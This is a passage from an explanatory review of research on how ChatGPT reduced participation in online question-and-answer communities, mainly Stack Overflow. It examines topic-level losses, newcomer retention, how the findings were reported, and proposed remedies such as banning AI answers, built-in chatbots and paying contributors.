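Their result weakens the social explanation. People go to r/tax mainly for answers about tax, and if forums like that kept their posts, Reddit's developer forums may not have needed strong social ties to keep theirs. But the result doesn't refute the explanation, because even a tax forum offers sympathy and stories from people who have had the same problem, which Stack Overflow's rules discourage. Also, only three of the 26 informational forums are about programming, where ChatGPT was especially useful. If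 those three had lost 15% of their posts, the group's average would have dropped by only about 2%.

A more direct test would be to check whether informational forums lost more posts than emotional-support forums. Ibrahim and Zaki made that comparison but decline to interpret it, because posting in the two kinds of forum was already diverging by about 10% a year. They conclude that the data around ChatGPT's launch cannot yet show whether social value protects a community or whether the most personal communities decline first. Answering that question would also require individual posting histories, which they chose not to collect because their sample includes forums for bereaved people and abuse survivors.

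### Which topics lost questions

Burtch, Lee and Chen base their case that specialised knowledge protected participation on Stack Overflow alone. Participation there fell sharply in topics such as Python, CSS (which controls the look of web pages) and Pandas (a Python library for handling tables of data). It fell only slightly for Spring (a framework for building companies' server software), the cloud services AWS and Azure, and Docker (a tool for packaging programs so that they run on any machine).

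They give two reasons for this. ChatGPT was trained on less public text about the second set of technologies, and the answers often depend on how a particular company has set up its systems, which ChatGPT had no information about.

Burtch and colleagues checked the point about public text using GitHub, where programmers publish their code. They plotted the number of active projects using each language or framework beside the estimated effect on questions about it. Topics with more public code tended to have larger declines in questions, a pattern they call "a rough correlation". An early version of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also found that more popular programming languages lost more activity.

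The amount of public code is hard to separate from other features of a popular language. Python attracts many students with simple questions. People who ask about Spring or Azure are more often at work, and some employers, including Samsung, had banned chatbots. The unit of measurement may matter too. The regression in the conference version uses the number of questions rather than percentage changes, so a topic that loses 10% of 1,000 questions appears harder hit than one that loses 20% of 200.

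The column also describes Spring, AWS and Azure as "proprietary and closed technologies", but Spring is open source, so anyone can read its code. Missing context is therefore a better explanation than missing text, at least for Spring.

All 50 topics in the study were among the most popular on the site. AWS and Docker have extensive public documentation and years of answered questions. The study compares very popular topics with slightly less popular ones, so it can't show what happened to obscure subjects, where training data was scarce.

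Neha Sharma, a professor at the Wharton business school, studied how new the questions on Stack Overflow were. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the share of previously unseen types of question rose by 8.6 percentage points within four months of ChatGPT's release, and that after seven months the share had reached 40.9%. This is consistent with people taking routine questions to chatbots first. But the share of novel questions can rise while their number falls, as long as the number of routine questions falls faster.

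### Newcomers and regulars

A comparison across subjects offers a wider test. In August 2026 Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University posted a study of seven Stack Exchange sites on the preprint server Research Square. All seven share the same interface, reputation system and moderation tools, which removes much of the difficulty of comparing Stack Overflow with Reddit. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) gives the share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving:

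| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-heavy: Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 5.5 | 48% |
| Academic: Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 | 24% |
| Practical: Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 1.8 | 26% |

Du and colleagues see larger falls on sites where a chatbot can more easily produce the knowledge. That pattern holds in percentage points, but in relative terms the code-heavy sites stand out while the academic and practical ones look much the same. Activity on Cooking and Travel also fell about 40% from its 2020 peak, so knowledge gained from experience did not keep those sites busy, although some of that loss came before ChatGPT.

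Regulars, meaning people with at least ten recorded interactions, stayed at about the same rate as before. In the code-heavy communities, the share still active after a year went from 57.7% to 54.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant. This fits the argument that social ties protected participation, since regulars are the people most likely to have ties. But even at the old rate, more than four in ten left each year. A group of 70 that keeps 55% of its members a year and gains nobody is down to about four after five years. The connected core of the Data Science site shrank from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024, and the regulars who stayed could not make up for the newcomers who no longer did.

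### Whether thin training data still protects a topic

How long specialised knowledge protects participation in a topic depends on how much the models improve. Burtch, Lee and Chen wrote in 2023 that the quality of output based on public data "appears to be peaking". They cited work reporting that GPT's answers had started to get worse, and a suggestion that AI-generated text was contaminating training data.

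Coding models kept improving after 2023. By 2026, coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code took instructions in ordinary language and often finished work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Dropbox's former chief technology officer, Aditya Agarwal, as saying it was clear that "we will never ever write code by hand again".

In the column's defence, its claim was about what models could learn from public text, and much of the later progress came from elsewhere. Developers trained models on programming tasks that a computer can check, and let them run code and look things up. But how a chatbot learned to answer makes little difference to a community.

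These changes also weaken both reasons Burtch, Lee and Chen gave for the smaller losses in topics like AWS. A model that can search the current documentation depends less on having seen it in training. An agent working inside a company's code can read the configuration files and error messages that a programmer in 2023 would have had to describe. Models still can't use knowledge that nobody has written down or that a company won't give them access to.

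Stack Overflow's later figures suggest that the protection did not last. The entire site received fewer than 1,500 questions in July 2026, so any specialised topic that had received that many a month in 2022 must have declined too. Chatbots may not directly account for the whole decline, because a programmer with a difficult Azure problem also has less reason to post once the people who could answer have left.

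## What practitioners and the press were told

Burtch, Lee and Chen's findings reached managers and developers through talks, a magazine column and other people's summaries. The general message stayed the same, but the stated size of the loss, the description of Reddit and the claims about workplaces changed.

Written records exist for two of the talks. On 15 December 2023, Burtch spoke at a webinar run by a research programme at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. AI at Wharton's *AI and Wellbeing* summarises the webinar. On 11 June 2024, Burtch gave an online lecture for TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, with the same title as the column.

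| Date | Venue | Daily visits lost | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Wharton webinar | about 1 million | 15% |
| March 2024 | Column | not given | about 12% |
| May 2024 | Journal paper | about 1 million | about 12% |
| June 2024 | TU Wien slides | about 1 million | about 15% |

One million daily visits is 12% of 8.3 million but 15% of 6.7 million. None of the four accounts explains the difference. The higher figure reappeared a month after the journal paper, so the change wasn't a simple correction.

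SimilarWeb's monthly totals, as reported by Analytics India Magazine, support the lower figure. Stack Overflow had 279 million visits in November 2022, or 9.3 million a day, and 247 million in December, or 8.0 million a day. A million visits is 11% of November's daily traffic and 12.5% of December's. Rounding could explain much of the gap, though, since "about 1 million" might mean 1.2 million, which is 15% of December's daily traffic.

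The Wharton summary also describes the loss as a 15% decline in traffic over about four months. That sounds like a drop from one date to another, but Burtch, Lee and Chen estimated how far traffic fell below a counterfactual.

### From developer forums to offices

According to AI at Wharton, "nothing changed at Reddit", but Burtch, Lee and Chen had studied only its developer forums. WikiResearch, a social-media account that shares new research, also wrote of "Reddit communities" in general. Gao and Hahn's study of advice forums suggests that other parts of Reddit may have fared worse.

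At the webinar, Burtch also said the results could apply more generally, and that one might worry about new employees failing to connect with their colleagues. In the journal paper, he and his colleagues argue that junior people have thinner networks, so they lose more when contact with peers declines. The worry is reasonable, but they concede that their data can't show whether this is happening in workplaces. Unlike a stranger on Stack Overflow, a new employee has a manager, a team and meetings to attend.

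SmarterArticles describes a study of roughly 12,000 office workers in which generative AI widened people's networks but also nudged them towards colleagues they already relied on. The wider networks are evidence against Burtch's worry, but the pull towards familiar colleagues might still leave out newcomers, whom nobody relies on yet.

In *Where Generative AI Could Enhance Employee Engagement*, written for the website Reworked, Laurence Lock Lee (2024) drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the same study. Lock Lee co-founded Swoop Analytics, a firm that analyses workplace social networks. Lock Lee expected chatbots to shrink or eliminate company communities that only exchange information, leaving the more human ones to thrive, and called this "a good thing".

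The study doesn't support the claim about thriving. Reddit's developer forums held steady, but the authors did not find that the forums gained from Stack Overflow's losses. Lock Lee also reports that, in Swoop's benchmarks, communities where experts and learners share deeper knowledge had been deteriorating for nearly a decade. The decline began long before ChatGPT, so removing routine questions may not help these communities. It could even hurt them if newcomers join by asking such questions. Lock Lee planned to look for the effect in Swoop's next benchmark of Viva Engage, Microsoft's workplace network.

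Burtch and colleagues made a firmer claim about answer quality to the Vienna audience than in the journal. In the slides, they ask whether quality declined and answer "Yes", adding that the rise in down-voted answers "appears to be driven by a shrinking crowd".

The slides, unlike the column, also show that the effect disappears once the regression includes a separate constant for each user, which compares each person's answers with that same person's earlier ones. Apparently, more of the answers came from people whose answers tend to score badly, rather than individual answerers starting to get worse scores. This fits Burtch, Lee and Chen's account of good contributors leaving. It also counts against the possibility that voters became harsher, since that should have lowered everybody's scores. However, only people who answered both before and after ChatGPT's release can contribute to this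 comparison.

### What the press used instead

Few news stories seem to name Burtch, Lee or Chen. Their university published a short notice in February 2025 that mostly quoted the paper's abstract. Most reporting on Stack Overflow's decline used other figures.

Early stories used SimilarWeb's raw traffic figures. Analytics India Magazine reported that visits fell 12% between November and December 2022. Unlike the column's 12%, this figure includes the usual Christmas lull. Stack Overflow told the magazine that it had seen no material impact from ChatGPT. In May 2023 Slashdot's *'Stack Overflow is ChatGPT Casualty'* reported a SimilarWeb analysis, which found that traffic had been falling since the beginning of 2022 and that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, might have contributed.

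INET Oxford's *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow* reproduces the press release for the rival study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The release focuses mainly on the risk that AI developers will run short of public text to train on. According to the release, the quality of posts did not fall significantly. A manager who read both the release and the column would have found contradictory accounts of whether answers got worse.

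In July 2026 reporters covered Kenny Ching's study of departing experts. The News International opened its story with a fall of nearly 76% in monthly questions since ChatGPT's launch. That would leave about 26,000 questions a month, but Stack Overflow had received fewer than 2,000 in June, so the figure was badly out of date. TechRadar's story, *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026), had the phrase "Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival" in its page title, which is a stronger claim than the evidence from votes supports.

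The next wave of attention came in August and did not stem from a study. According to Huxiu, the developer Daniel Lockyer posted a chart of the site's public question counts on X, and another developer, Pieter Levels, reposted it and asked what future models would train on.

### Advice for communities and employers

Most of the advice in the Communications of the ACM column is posed as questions for other researchers. How can communities become more sociable without becoming worse at answering questions? Would it help to build a chatbot into the site, restrict chatbot use at work, or pay contributors?

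Burtch, Lee and Chen are more direct in the journal paper, where they tell community managers to counter the influence of chatbots "by enabling socialization". The Vienna slides go furthest, with four recommendations headed "What to Do?". Most of these concern employees and organisations, although the data came entirely from public websites.

### Restricting AI

The restrictions the column discusses are workplace rules. An employer that bans chatbots might keep its staff asking one another for help. Burtch, Lee and Chen note that employees reportedly keep using ChatGPT anyway, and nobody seems to have tested whether such rules preserve knowledge sharing inside a company.

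Researchers have studied a weaker measure, banning AI-written answers in public communities. Such bans keep AI out of the answers, but anyone can still ask ChatGPT the same question.

Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned ChatGPT answers because they couldn't keep up. According to the explanation quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, AI answers were arriving in the thousands, and spotting a bad one often took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject.

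*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex and received more up-votes than those on the forum. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

The ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, so comparing the two sites can't easily separate the ban's effect from ChatGPT's. The study also includes an experiment with 440 participants, who tried harder to display their knowledge when the rules restricted AI content. The experiment helps explain the longer answers, but not the drop in posting.

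Other Stack Exchange communities introduced bans later, or not at all, which allows a better comparison. Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that bans reduced the number and quality of questions and answers. They suggest that the human answers that partly replaced the AI ones were even worse on average, and that fewer and poorer answers then discouraged people from asking questions. The vicious cycle described in the column depends on a similar effect, which few other researchers have tried to test.

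*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result. The researchers matched 18 Stack Exchange communities that had announced bans by April 2023 with similar communities that had not. Questions rose by 13% on average after a ban. The number of answers per question stayed the same, but the share of questions that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

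Questions increased where language models were less reliable and where members expected social interaction. This finding is the most direct support for the column's social advice, because it suggests that a community can attract questions by promising human answers. But the promise seems to work only where people already wanted human contact, and programming sites got no measurable benefit.

The studies may disagree because they cover different communities. Ma and colleagues describe the earlier sample as dominated by Stack Overflow. If so, its negative result may apply mostly to programmers. Their own result also has a weakness, because communities chose whether to ban AI answers. Those that did may have had more energetic moderators, a difference that matching on observable characteristics could miss.

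### Putting a chatbot inside the community

The column's example of a built-in chatbot is OverflowAI, a set of AI features that Stack Overflow announced in July 2023. The authors expected a built-in chatbot to do poorly on an open site, where users could go to other chatbots, but better inside a company that blocked the alternatives. The Vienna slides also give OverflowAI as an example of placing AI where people already collaborate, alongside wikis and discussion forums.

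In *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) studied how Stack Overflow's users responded to the company's AI plans from April 2023 to July 2025. Users had given the early ban on AI answers 5,249 more up-votes than down-votes, the highest score ever on the forum for discussing the network. After the company overturned the ban without consulting moderators, they went on strike from June to August 2023, and 125 of them signed an open letter.

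The company's later announcements did badly with the same voters:

| Announcement | Net votes |
|---|---|
| 2025 developer survey | −131 |
| ChatGPT integration | −216 |
| Partnership with Google | −459 |
| Partnership with OpenAI | −1,065 |

Some users defaced or deleted their own posts to protest the partnerships. Scholtz and colleagues closely read 81 of the most influential responses and found complaints about credit, pay, consent, trust and representation. They make no causal claim, and people who argue about company policy are not typical users. Users were also voting on announcements, so the votes can't show whether OverflowAI itself brought anyone back or drove anyone away. The number of questions kept falling, which is consistent with the authors' low expectations for an open site.

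In July 2025 Stack Overflow announced a new mission, to be "the world's most vital source for technologists", drawing on both community expertise and AI. It also renamed its data-licensing business Knowledge Solutions. The number of questions kept falling over the following year despite the company's changes. The column's advice was meant to help the remaining members feel more connected to one another, which question counts don't measure.

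### Paying and recognising contributors

Burtch, Lee and Chen argue in the column that contributors should be rewarded because they never received the full value of their work, and that chatbots make this problem worse. They ask whether Reddit, which had begun charging for automated access to its data, should share some of the revenue with users.

Some contributors clearly want to be paid for their content. Among the responses about compensation that Scholtz and colleagues examined, 99% of reactions were negative, and a comment in favour of paying the people who wrote the content scored +104. This doesn't show that payment would lead them to contribute more, and no community appears to have shared its licensing revenue in a way that would test this.

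For employers, the slides propose rewarding staff with recognition instead of money for checking their colleagues' AI output, which should catch errors and bring people into contact. The model is LinkedIn's programme for employees to thank one another, and the slide links to a case study by Workhuman, which sells such programmes. The case study is about keeping staff, so it doesn't test whether recognition leads anyone to check AI output.

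Burtch and Lee had studied something closer to this. Burtch's Boston University profile lists a 2022 paper they wrote with two colleagues about an experiment with the awards that Reddit users give one another for creative content. But making something original is quite different from checking a colleague's AI-written report, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT was released.

### Shared chatbots and introductions to experts

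Another recommendation is to design AI tools for groups. People generally use ChatGPT alone, whereas the image generator Midjourney ran inside the chat service Discord, where newcomers could watch other people's requests and learn from them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a shared chatbot preserves contact among colleagues or members of a forum. People also like that a beginner can ask a chatbot a basic question and, as SmarterArticles points out, "nobody laughs at you". A shared chatbot would take that away.

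Finally, the slides suggest that AI answers should come with the names of human experts, taken from the expertise-search tools that many companies already have. The column adds that these experts could verify a chatbot's answers. There is probably some demand for this, since Huxiu reports that most developers distrust AI output, but it also reports that fewer experts are willing to answer.

Lock Lee tried a small version with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. He showed it a diagram of the connections among ten people and asked whom a newcomer should meet. It named Edward, who had direct links to six of the others. When Lock Lee asked who could best reach everyone, it named Fred. Lock Lee thought the advice imperfect but practical. The exercise tested whether a model could read a diagram. A real trial would have to test whether people contact the experts it names and whether those experts reply.
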